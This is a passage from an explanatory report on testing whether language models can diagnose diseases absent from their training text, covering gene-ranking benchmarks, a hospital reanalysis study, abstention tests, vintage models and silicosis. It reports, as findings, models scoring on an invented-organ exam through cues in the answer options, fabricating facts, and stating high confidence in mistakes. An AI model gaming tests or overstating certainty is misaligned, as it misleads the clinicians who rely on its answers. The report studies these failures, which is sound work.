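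| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | +1.1 | 29.6 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | – | 37.7 | – |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | +5.6 | 51.9 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | −3.2 | 43.6 | +5.9 |

The 14-point gain was for superseded guidance. On current guidance, which matters more to a patient, the largest gain was 5.6 points, and two of the four combinations did worse than the model alone. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the search found the right guideline but also returned web pages that may have disagreed with it, and the model chose the wrong answer.

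## Newly discovered genetic diseases

When geneticists find that damage to a particular gene causes a disease, they publish the finding, so researchers can use the publication date to check whether a model's training text ended before the discovery. A model may also be able to name the gene even if the disease had no name when its training text ended, because genes are usually named before anyone links them to a disease. The gene involved in VEXAS was already called UBA1, and biologists had studied what its protein does. A model with a 2019 cutoff could in principle have answered "UBA1" for a patient with VEXAS.

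This makes the test fairer to both views. A model that can only recall associations from its training data should pick a different gene that older articles link to similar symptoms, while a model that can apply its reasoning to new diseases should sometimes identify the right gene from its function in the body.

### Dated discoveries and stored genomes

The standard catalogue of genetic diseases is OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man). It adds about 200 new entries a year, according to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a 2024 study of Australian genetics services. An entry can appear some months after the first paper on a disease, so a careful test would use the paper's date.

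Laboratories also keep patients' genetic data, and a genome hardly changes, so doctors who found nothing in 2018 can return to the same data in 2026 and check it against eight more years of discoveries. The Australian study cites a review of 29 studies in which such reanalysis, typically after about two years, gave a diagnosis to 10% of previously undiagnosed patients.

Most new diagnoses in old cases need not involve new diseases. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* describes 553 patients whose genetic data researchers had searched without success in 2020. A second search produced 33 diagnoses. Eight depended on new OMIM entries, such as one from 19 May 2021 linking the gene GEMIN5 to a shrinking cerebellum and severely arrested development. The other 25 came from variants (changes in a gene) that the first analysis had missed. An AI system that solves old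 cases may therefore have found evidence that was already available when the cases were first analysed.

### Exomiser and the 5,213 published cases

The largest comparison on genetic diseases is *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models against Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use. The 5,213 patients came from 726 publications and had 378 different diseases. Experts had recorded each patient's findings in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary whose terms range from general, such as "abnormality of the nervous system", to very specific. The language models received these terms in a short written description, and Exomiser received them directly. Neither was given any genetic data.

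Exomiser works from a database in which curators have listed the typical findings of each known disease. It looks for the diseases whose lists most resemble the patient's. The patient's findings and the listed ones rarely match word for word, so programs of this kind need a measure of how close two terms are. A common one starts from how rare a term is:

IC(t) = −log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of diseases in the database that have finding t or a more specific form of it. The similarity of two findings is the information content (IC) of the most specific term that covers both. If half of all diseases affect the nervous system, two findings with only that in common score 1. If both fall under a term that applies to one disease in 64, they score 6. Exomiser's scoring is more elaborate, but the principle is similar. Once a disease has a profile, the number of articles that mention it doesn't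 affect its score.

| System | Correct diagnosis ranked first (%) | In the top 3 (%) | In the top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5 | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 23.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| Meditron3-70B | 19 | 28 | 31 |
| MedFound-176B | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The best language model, o1-preview, scored well below Exomiser. The two lowest-scoring models are medical ones, and MedFound's score is so low that it probably didn't answer in the required form. As of December 2026, all seven models are nearly two years old or older. Exomiser may also have had an advantage, because its disease profiles and the test patients both come from published literature, and some patients may have been used for both. Several of the researchers helped develop Exomiser.

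Reese and colleagues broke the results down by affected organ system and by the number of findings recorded, and Exomiser performed best in every group. They did not break the results down by when each disease was discovered. They count over 10,000 known rare diseases. If 200 new ones are described each year, a model whose training text ended a year before the test would not have seen about 2% of known rare diseases. That would be about eight of the 378 diseases in the test, too few to noticeably change the overall score.

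Reese and colleagues' scoring would complicate a breakdown by date. Geleophysic dysplasia, for instance, has several genetic forms that look alike, so they accepted the general name as correct for all of them. That is reasonable without genetic data. But if geneticists had found another gene for it last year, a model could have earned full marks with a name that had been in use for decades. Anyone sorting the cases by date would have to separate new diseases from newly discovered causes of old ones. Reese and colleagues have published all the prompts and responses, so somebody could do this without rerunning the models.

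Exomiser also has a cutoff. The team used a database release from June 2024, and in this test the program could output only diseases in that database. But adding a disease to the database is much easier than retraining a language model, because a curator only has to enter the disease's findings.

Exomiser can also use genetic data to give a high score to a gene that no one has yet linked to a human disease. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) describe its component methods in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*. One uses what is known about human patients, another compares the patient with mice that have damage to the corresponding gene, and a third uses networks of interacting proteins. Such a gene can score highly, for example, because mice with the same damage have similar problems. This is a modest, fixed version of the reasoning that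 people hope language models can do.

### The preference for well-studied genes

A language model has no curated profile to consult, and the amount written about a gene seems to affect how readily the model suggests it. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave five models the findings of 276 patients and asked which genes to test. The models favoured highly cited genes, such as BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN, all best known for their part in cancer. GPT-4 did best, with the right gene among its top 10 suggestions for 13.9% of patients and among its top 50 for 17.0%. These models are now largely outdated.

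The prompts may have contributed to this, because the standard ones illustrated the answer format with "ABC1, BRAC2, BRAC1", in which the last two look like misspellings of BRCA2 and BRCA1. However, *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (Neeley, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference with a different method. For each of 1,353 patients with known diagnoses, the researchers had models rank lists of 5, 25 or 50 genes that included the right one. GPT-4 ranked the right gene first about 30% of the time. The right gene tended to rank lower if it had few entries in ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories report variants.

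A gene also ranked lower if it came late in the list, although the order had no medical meaning. GPT-3.5's accuracy improved when Neeley and colleagues split the lists at random into groups of five, repeated this several times and averaged the scores. They think the method reduces both biases. It should reduce the effect of order, but it can't add information about genes that rarely appeared in a model's training data.

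It is reasonable to prefer well-studied genes. Many of them are well studied because they explain many patients' illnesses, so they have a higher prior probability of being the cause. But a gene that nobody has yet linked to a disease will often have little written about it, so a preference that helps with most patients would work against those with a new disease.

Two of these teams also tried to test models on material from after the cutoff. Kim and colleagues collected descriptions of 130 more patients from recent publications and got results consistent with the earlier ones. But they found these patients by searching for genes from their first set, in which every diagnosis dated from before 2021, so they were testing the models on unseen cases of old diseases.

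Kafkas and colleagues tested language models on new variants, but the diseases were already in OMIM. They chose 100 variants, each in a different gene, that ClinVar had added between July and October 2023, after GPT-4's cutoff of April 2023. They mixed the affected gene with up to 99 others, chosen at random, and found that language models could rank the genes as well as Exomiser's methods or better. The list of findings came from the standard description of the disease instead of from a patient. The prompts named the genes but didn't describe the variants. A model that had read about the gene and its disease needed no information about the variant, so the variant's date hardly mattered.

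One of Kafkas and colleagues' prompts would suit a real test of new diseases. In it, they asked the model to consider what each gene does, where in the body it is active and what happens to animals when it is damaged, and to rank genes without any such evidence last. They also used GPT-4 to suggest genes that might explain suspected genetic diseases in 32 families in Riyadh. Experts found some of its suggestions plausible, but the model sometimes made things up, and identifying a plausible gene falls well short of confirming a diagnosis.

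### The reanalysis of 376 unsolved cases

On 18 June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published the best-known study of this kind in *NEJM AI*. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how they used o3 Deep Research, a version of o3 that searches the literature before it answers, on 376 cases that specialists had failed to diagnose. Most of the patients had fallen ill as children, though some were adults by the time of the study.

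For each case, the team gave the model a coded list of findings, basic facts such as age, and a table of variants with the common ones removed. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and give its evidence. Each case took about six to ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). At least two researchers then reviewed each candidate. They counted a diagnosis only if experts had classified the variant as harmful or probably harmful, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and doctors had given the family the result.

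| Group | Cases | Confirmed diagnoses | Yield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3 |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8 |

Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries: someone elsewhere had already made the diagnosis, but the team's records didn't include it. These seven are good evidence that the model's answers were right, since the reviewers didn't know the diagnoses either. But they were not new diagnoses, and without them the yield falls to 11 in 376, or 2.9%. An older European project reached a similar figure without a language model. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* (2021) reports that a program searched the data of 4,411 undiagnosed patients for known harmful variants, and that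 doctors had solved 120 of the cases, or 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the patients were different.

The team did not count the false leads. In OpenAI's recorded discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, one of the study's authors, says that the model usually nominated between two and half a dozen possibilities per case, and that sometimes none was right. For 376 cases, that would mean roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates for 18 diagnoses. The model also gave a confidence score, so reviewers didn't have to treat all candidates alike. On cases with known answers, the score averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. In the European project, by comparison, doctors had solved about one in five of the cases that the program flagged.

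It is also unclear how many of the 18 diagnoses rested on links published after the first analysis. In the same discussion, Catherine Brownstein, another author, says that some did but doesn't give a number. In those cases, the patient had a variant already known to be harmful, in a gene that nobody had linked to these symptoms when the case first came in.

Even these diseases were not necessarily new to the model. The hospital had built up its cases over 10 or 15 years, while o3's training text runs to May 2024. A link published in 2018 would have been unavailable to a geneticist in 2015 but could have been in o3's training text, and o3 could search for anything more recent. The study is therefore good evidence that rereading old cases with up-to-date knowledge helps patients, but it doesn't show how much the model remembered, looked up or worked out. When an audience member asked how much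 of the gain came from reasoning and how much from having the right data, Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI said the data had definitely mattered and couldn't recall whether they had tested any other model.

The clearest sign of inference among the confirmed diagnoses came from the case of a young patient with psychosis. The model identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22, linked it to the patient's heart and immune problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The table didn't list the deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it. However, the resulting condition, DiGeorge syndrome, has been known for decades.

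A case outside the 18 is more relevant to new diseases. The patient had vitiligo (patches of skin without pigment), a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs, and the hospital's experts had returned to the case several times. The model pointed to a small deletion in S1PR1, a gene for a receptor on the surface of cells. Brownstein did not believe it at first, but the model had found a paper from around 2000 suggesting that the gene might be involved in vitiligo, and had combined it with others on how the receptor works. If laboratory work confirms the link, a language model will have helped to identify a genetic cause before anyone had established it. It would have done so by searching old papers rather than relying on memory alone. One promising case also does not show how many similar suggestions will turn out to be wrong.

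### Patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network

An earlier, smaller study drew its patients from the same US network whose referral letters Buckley and colleagues used to test Dr. CaBot. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 patients from the network's Vanderbilt University site, all of whom eventually received a diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B the summary that doctors had written when each patient applied. Two doctors scored the resulting lists of diagnoses without knowing which model had produced them.

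GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of the patients and Llama for 10.0%. Doctors in the network had made the exact diagnosis by reviewing the records in 5.6% of cases. Counting near misses, such as the right condition with the wrong genetic subtype, raises GPT-4o's figure to 23.3% and Llama's to 16.7%.

Shyr and colleagues report that GPT-4o's advantage over the doctors was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but their test treated the doctors' 5.6% as an exact figure. If that figure means the doctors diagnosed five of the same 90 patients, the p-value is between about 0.02 and 0.14, depending on how many of those five GPT-4o also diagnosed. GPT-4o also had the benefit of hindsight. The network diagnosed these patients between November 2016 and April 2024. A doctor who reviewed a case in 2016 could not have known about a disease first described in 2019, but GPT-4o's training data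 could have included it.

The same dates limit what the study can show about new diseases. Doctors can rarely diagnose a disease before someone has described it, and GPT-4o's training text runs to late 2023, so only patients diagnosed in the last few months of the study could have had a disease new to the model. Shyr and colleagues don't report results by date.

### A test sorted by date of discovery

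Researchers already have the materials for a proper test. They would start with diseases first described in the last few years, dating each by its earliest paper or preprint, and put newly found genetic causes of known conditions in a separate group. For each disease, they would give the model the findings of a patient from the discovery paper and a randomly ordered list of perhaps 50 genes, one of them correct. The others should be genes in which the patient also has variants, since randomly chosen genes are easier to rule out.

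The models should have known cutoffs, and there should be at least two of them, so that some diseases are new to one model and not to the other. Suppose the older model's text ends in 2023 and the newer one's in 2025. Both could have read about diseases described in 2022, but only the newer model could have read about those from 2024. The value of having read about a disease is then:

(newer model − older model, on 2024 diseases) − (newer model − older model, on 2022 diseases)

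Suppose the older model scored 30% on the 2022 diseases and 12% on the 2024 ones, and the newer model scored 40% and 35%. The newer model would lead by 10 points on the 2022 diseases and 23 points on the 2024 ones, so the result would be 23 − 10 = 13 points. The subtraction allows for the newer model being better in general and for the more recent diseases being harder. The older model's 12% is just as important. Guessing among 50 genes would score 2%, so 12% would mean that the model could sometimes identify a disease gene before it had read about the disease.

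Each model would answer without search, with unrestricted search, and with a search limited to papers published before the discovery. The last condition would show how often a model can do what o3 may have done with S1PR1. Researchers should also compare genes with similar amounts of earlier literature, because otherwise the models' bias towards well-studied genes could look like an effect of the cutoff. They should include some lists without the right gene, to test whether the models answer that none fits.

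Sample size would be less of a problem than with the New England Journal's cases. The best language model in Reese and colleagues' study scored 23.6%. By the formula used for date splits, detecting a fall from that score to 10% would take about 115 diseases in each group. Patients with the same disease can't count separately, just as repeated runs on one patient can't. But OMIM adds more than 115 diseases a year, even if some of its entries would be unsuitable.

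The dates would be imperfect because a single case report or a study in mice may point to a link before geneticists establish it, so the training data of a model with an earlier cutoff might contain a strong hint. Researchers could search for such hints and analyse those diseases separately, although good geneticists also make use of such hints.

None of these teams has run this test. The nearest result comes from AI-MARRVEL, a machine-learning program that ranks genetic variants but is not a language model. Baylor College of Medicine reports that the program placed two newly reported disease genes among its top candidates for two patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Software can evidently rank a gene highly before its link to a disease is well known, but two successes are too few to estimate how often it does so.

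## Tests in which the right answer lies outside the training text

Researchers can test how a model performs when the answer wasn't in its training text, even before a new disease appears. They can invent medical facts, remove the right answer from a list of options, or train a model only on text from before a chosen date.

### An invented organ

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, so that no model could have read about it. A doctor wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote exam questions from their own textbook. There were 488 questions in all, each with four options and one right answer. Two doctors checked 100 of them and rated their quality at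 almost 7 out of 7.

The researchers put the questions to a range of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, without showing them the textbooks. On average, the models answered 63.8% correctly. The two doctors, who hadn't seen the textbooks either, each scored 27%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. They said they had to guess because many questions required facts about made-up terms.

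The models must have got their information from the test itself. To see where it came from, Griot and colleagues hid the questions from DeepSeek-V3, an open model, and showed it only the four options. It still picked the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it saw the question too. Nearly half of its advantage over guessing (21.5 of 45.1 points) could therefore be obtained from the options alone, so the test partly measures exam technique. One of the model's explanations was that very specific answers are often correct in exams when the others are generic. Another was that the option it chose looked the most "constructed".

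The cues may be stronger here than in an ordinary exam because language models wrote the questions, and other language models may spot their habits of wording more easily than doctors do. GPT-4 Turbo took an exam it had helped to write. The researchers took some precautions, such as using two different question writers and shuffling the options, but questions written by doctors would be a useful check.

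The rest of DeepSeek's advantage came from seeing the question, and some of it may reflect real inference. For example, the model answered as if an invented autoimmune disease behaved like real ones. This sometimes led to the right answer, as people who think clinical reasoning carries over would expect, but often to a wrong one. DeepSeek's answers also contained made-up facts, such as that an imaginary scan was the best test for an imaginary disease. Prompting it to reason step by step made almost no difference (70.3%).

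A model that relies on the wording of the four answer options would not have that help when diagnosing a new disease in a hospital. A fairer test would describe a patient with an invented disease and ask for a free-text answer. Researchers would also need to keep inventing diseases, because the paper describing the Glianorex may be in the training data of models trained after mid-2025.

### Taking the right answer off the list

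Bedi, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) used real medicine instead in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms, reasoning step by step.

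| Model | Original questions (%) | Right answer removed (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The article's text assigns three of these falls to the wrong models, but its table is consistent and agrees with The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest falls. DeepSeek-R1's fall was only six questions, barely enough to rule out chance.

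A patient with a new disease presents a similar problem, because every diagnosis the model knows is wrong. "None of the other answers" corresponds to the catch-all in Bayes' rule. But the test is easier than the real situation. In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, they removed the answer "Reassurance". A model can work out that the patient needs only reassurance, see that it isn't listed and choose "none". With a new disease, the model doesn't know the right answer, so it can only judge how well the known diseases fit. The large falls are therefore discouraging for the older models, but a good score would not prove that a model could recognise that a new disease is none of the ones it knows.

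The test also doesn't penalise choosing "none" too often. A model that always did so would get all 68 altered questions right, and the original versions wouldn't reveal the problem because they didn't include "none" as a wrong option. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) makes a related criticism of abstention tests that remove information, which assume that a model should abstain whenever something is missing. A doctor can often still decide. If a risk score adds up points and the patient already has enough to need treatment, one unknown item doesn't change the decision.

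### Newer tests of abstention

All six of those models are well over a year old. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, the newest of which, GPT-5.2, is about a year old as of December 2026. Their hardest questions came from the JAMA medical journals' Clinical Challenges, which describe a real patient and ask what the reader would do next. Guo, Yan and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the Above" and kept three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in about half the cases and GPT-4o in about 30%.

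The wording of that option mattered a great deal. When Guo and colleagues changed it to "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and when they changed it to "I need assistance", 20% of the time. When they offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, the model chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. A hospital that wants a model to flag unusual patients might get twice as many flags by asking whether any listed diagnosis fits as by offering "I don't know" as an answer.

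Guo and colleagues call the difference between accuracy on normal questions and abstention on altered ones the "humility deficit", and found that it generally grows with model size. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because the deficit can't exceed a model's accuracy on normal questions. It can be at most 25 points for a small model that gets 25% of them right, but up to 90 points for a model that gets 90% right. Guo and colleagues also write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate, but their own results show that GPT-4o and several smaller models abstained less. Like Bedi and colleagues, they didn't offer "none" as an option when the right answer was present, so they couldn't count how often models chose "none" wrongly.

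GPT-5.5, a still newer model, did better on a different set of questions. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* that models often failed to identify questions that the available information couldn't answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) describes a new run of their test, MetaMedQA, on 1,373 questions. GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% of the questions whose right answer was missing and 56.2% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 19.1% and 25.9% for GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model. Abstention is evidently improving, but GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the questions with a missing answer, and it reported high confidence in its mistakes.

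It's not clear that models abstain because the evidence is poor. *Knowing When to Abstain* used GPT-4.1 mini to delete facts that a reader needed to answer each question. It measured a model's uncertainty as the number of answer options it needed to be 90% sure of including the right one. Deleting the facts usually raised this number less than adding an option to abstain did. The models reacted more to the form of the question than to the missing evidence, but a question about a new disease would be unusual only in its evidence.

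### Models that stop in 1930 and 1913

Vintage language models come closer to the real problem because their training text ends before doctors had described many diseases that are now familiar. The largest such model at its release in April 2026 was Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works from that period are out of copyright in the United States.

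Levine and colleagues turned Talkie into a chatbot by first training it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar books. They then used modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

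TypewriterLM is smaller, with 7.24 billion parameters, and its training text stops at 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens, going through the text about two and a half times. Nearly 98% of this text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% from scientific papers from the Royal Society. To teach it to chat without teaching it modern ideas, they limited its example answers to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

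Both teams checked the cutoff by measuring how surprising the model found descriptions of dated events. If p(tᵢ) is the probability that a model gives to each token tᵢ as it reads, then:

surprise = −[ log₂ p(t₁) + log₂ p(t₂) + … + log₂ p(tₙ) ] ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is about one letter. Suppose a description is 60 bytes long and has 12 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 32, each token contributes 5 bits of surprise, for a total of 60 bits, or 1 bit per byte. At 1 in 64, the surprise would be 1.2 bits per byte.

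Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". The model's surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Later events might be harder for any model to predict, so such a rise needs comparing with a control model, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out. Luo and colleagues made that comparison with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose for the vintage models but stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. The rise began shortly before each cutoff, much like the gradual decline that Guan and colleagues saw with medical guidelines.

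### How later text leaks in

Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents containing anachronisms, but a version of Talkie could still describe laws passed under President Franklin Roosevelt. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can enter the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a later editor's introduction to an old book. Modern AI systems that transcribe scanned pages also sometimes insert modern facts.

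Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same kind of dating error. For journals and other series, the library's date could be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be treated as published before 1913. This matters especially for medicine, because many medical journals began in the nineteenth century and are still published. A 1985 volume with articles on AIDS could enter the training text in the same way.

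To estimate how much information about later events had leaked into the training text, Luo and colleagues asked vintage models to explain events and give their dates. The chat version of Talkie gave correct details for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff, and for 34.5% it also gave the right year. It gave correct details for 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cutoff, or about nine. That low number is reassuring, but the model also failed to recall nearly half of the famous events from before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, about 17 would have leaked. The true number is probably higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents, making it harder to recall. TypewriterLM recalled a much smaller share of events both before and after its cutoff.

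### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were June 1981 would be far cheaper. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such instructions work in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* They told models to ignore everything after a certain date, using only questions that the models could normally answer. Some were questions of fact, which asked directly about a later event. Others were questions of consequence, which asked about outcomes that a later event had influenced, without mentioning it. The table gives the share of answers that respected the cutoff.

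| Model | Direct, plain instruction (%) | Direct, best prompt (%) | Indirect, plain instruction (%) | Indirect, step by step (%) | Indirect, best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 80.3 | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 74.3 | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |

The best prompts had the model restate its cutoff, recall relevant facts with their dates, or do both before answering. Even in the best result, almost three in ten answers to indirect questions were still wrong. Reasoning step by step made the results worse, perhaps because it brought up more facts from after the cutoff. None of these models is recent, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

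Diagnostic questions are indirect, so a model pretending not to know about AIDS can avoid the name and still suggest a virus that destroys immune cells and spreads through blood and sex. That would look like brilliant reasoning from 1981 medicine, and nobody could tell whether the model had simply remembered the answer. The pretence can also fail because a modern model may not remember 1981 medicine very well. Guan and colleagues found that their models did far worse when asked to apply superseded guidelines, and suggest that training may cause models to forget older knowledge.

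The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes a compromise in which developers label every training document with its date, then ask the model to answer as if it were a chosen year. This might work better than an instruction alone, but the model would still have read text from after that year.

### A test with the first AIDS patients

No one seems to have published a test of a vintage model on diagnosis. Talkie and its twin would suit such a test well. A researcher could give both models the descriptions of the five AIDS patients in CDC's June 1981 report, since the twin's training text almost certainly covers AIDS and Talkie's should not.

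The researcher would have to describe the infections in older terms, because the descriptions contain words that doctors did not use in 1930, such as "cytomegalovirus". The researcher would also have to state that Pneumocystis pneumonia hardly ever occurs in healthy adults, because the descriptions were written for readers who already knew this. Each case should come in both old and modern wording, since style also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

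The scores for naming, describing and noticing should stay separate.

| Task | Answer that earns credit | Meaning of a success by Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | AIDS or HIV infection | Later text has leaked into its training |
| Mechanism | A loss of resistance to infection, acquired in adult life, from a cause the men shared and that may be contagious | It can infer a mechanism from older medicine |
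| Abstention | No known disease explains the illness | It can notice a poor fit, if it rarely says this about familiar diseases |

Both models should also diagnose patients with diseases that were well known by 1930, such as tuberculosis and pellagra, a vitamin deficiency. If the twin's lead is larger on the new diseases than on the old ones, the difference would roughly estimate how much reading about the new diseases helps, as in the proposed test on newly discovered genetic diseases. The old diseases would also provide a count of false alarms, which Bedi and colleagues' test lacks.

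Five men with the same illness count as only one disease, so the test would need many more diseases. An early cutoff makes more available, because Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and Kawasaki disease are all new to a model whose training text ends in 1930. The researcher could choose diseases that doctors first recognised from symptoms and simple examinations, since a 1930 model can't be expected to interpret a gene sequence.

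The small size of the models would make a failure hard to interpret. On a set of difficult school science questions, Talkie scored 35.6%, not far above guessing, and Qwen3-4B scored 51.6%. Talkie might fail to infer that something has damaged the men's immunity because models of its size are bad at inference, whatever their cutoff. Comparing it with its twin wouldn't fully settle this, because the twin could describe AIDS correctly from memory. There might then be a large gap between the two even if both were bad at inference. Testing both models on some invented diseases would help, since neither could rely on memory.

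Text quality also complicates the comparison with the twin. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-scanned old text as from human transcriptions of the same text. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin learned from web pages, which have no scanning errors. Its training also covered different subjects, perhaps including much more medicine. A low abstention score might come from the chat training rather than the cutoff.

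A success would be easier to interpret than a failure, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data. Small vintage models can sometimes solve problems that their training text doesn't cover. After seeing examples of Python, a programming language created decades after Talkie's 1930 cutoff, Talkie wrote a function that decodes a simple cipher when given the function that encodes it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, and all the correct programs from Levine and colleagues' vintage models were about that simple. Inferring an acquired immune disorder from five case reports would be much more impressive. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026, and running the test on models of several sizes would show whether the mechanism score rises with size.

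Researchers could also try more recent cutoffs. Luo and colleagues cite families of models, built for finance research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. One that stops in 2019 could be tested on the notes of the first COVID-19 patients in Wuhan without any rewriting, and VEXAS would be new to it as well. The largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, so small size would be an even greater problem. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a large model on documents in date order and saving a copy at the chosen year before continuing, so a model with a cutoff at the end of 2019 would not have to be small.

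## Illnesses caused by work and by medical treatment

A model can miss a disease that its training data covered thoroughly if the notes omit the patient's job or latest prescription. This risk is higher for illnesses caused by work or medical treatment (iatrogenic illnesses) than for most others. Often only the cause is new, and a model is unlikely to identify it unless the notes mention it.

These illnesses are common. *Occupational lung disease* (Howlett, Szram and Feary, 2025) attributes one in six cases of asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to exposures at work. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an estimate that such exposures cause 1.5 million deaths a year worldwide.

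### Silicosis from engineered stone

Silicosis is incurable scarring of the lungs caused by breathing in crystalline silica, a mineral found in many kinds of stone. Manufacturers make engineered stone for kitchen worktops by binding crushed quartz with resin. The material is usually more than 90% silica, compared with about 30% for granite. Manufacturers introduced it in the 1980s, but the first reports of silicosis in people who cut it appeared only in 2010.

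That year, a man in Texas who made these worktops saw a doctor after two years of coughing and breathlessness. The state health department did not hear of the case until May 2014. *Silicosis in a Countertop Fabricator* (Friedman, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) describes his case as the first of its kind in North America, although doctors in Israel, Italy and Spain had already published reports of clusters. *Severe Silicosis in Engineered Stone Fabrication Workers* (Rose, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2019) added 18 patients from four US states, two of whom had died.

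Health departments found far more cases once they looked for the disease. Heinzerling, Flattery and colleagues' *Silicosis among Workers Fabricating Engineered Stone (“Quartz”) Countertops* (2026) reports that California identified 592 cases between January 2019 and June 2026. Sixty-five of these workers had lung transplants and 31 died, at a median age of 52. The count was 432 in November 2025, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Silicosis Cases in Countertop Workers Continue to Rise* (2025). Some of the increase since then probably comes from better reporting, as California made reporting compulsory in June 2025. Australia banned engineered stone in 2024, and KQED's *Largest U.S. Doctors’ Group Supports Banning Countertop Material* reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association backed a near-complete US ban.

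In *Clinical Statement on Silicosis*, a draft for the British Thoracic Society, Feary, Barber and colleagues (2026) worry in particular that doctors will mistake silicosis for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease of unknown cause. The two diseases can look identical on a scan, both can raise the same enzyme in the blood, and a small biopsy from a patient with silicosis may show the clumps of immune cells typical of sarcoidosis.

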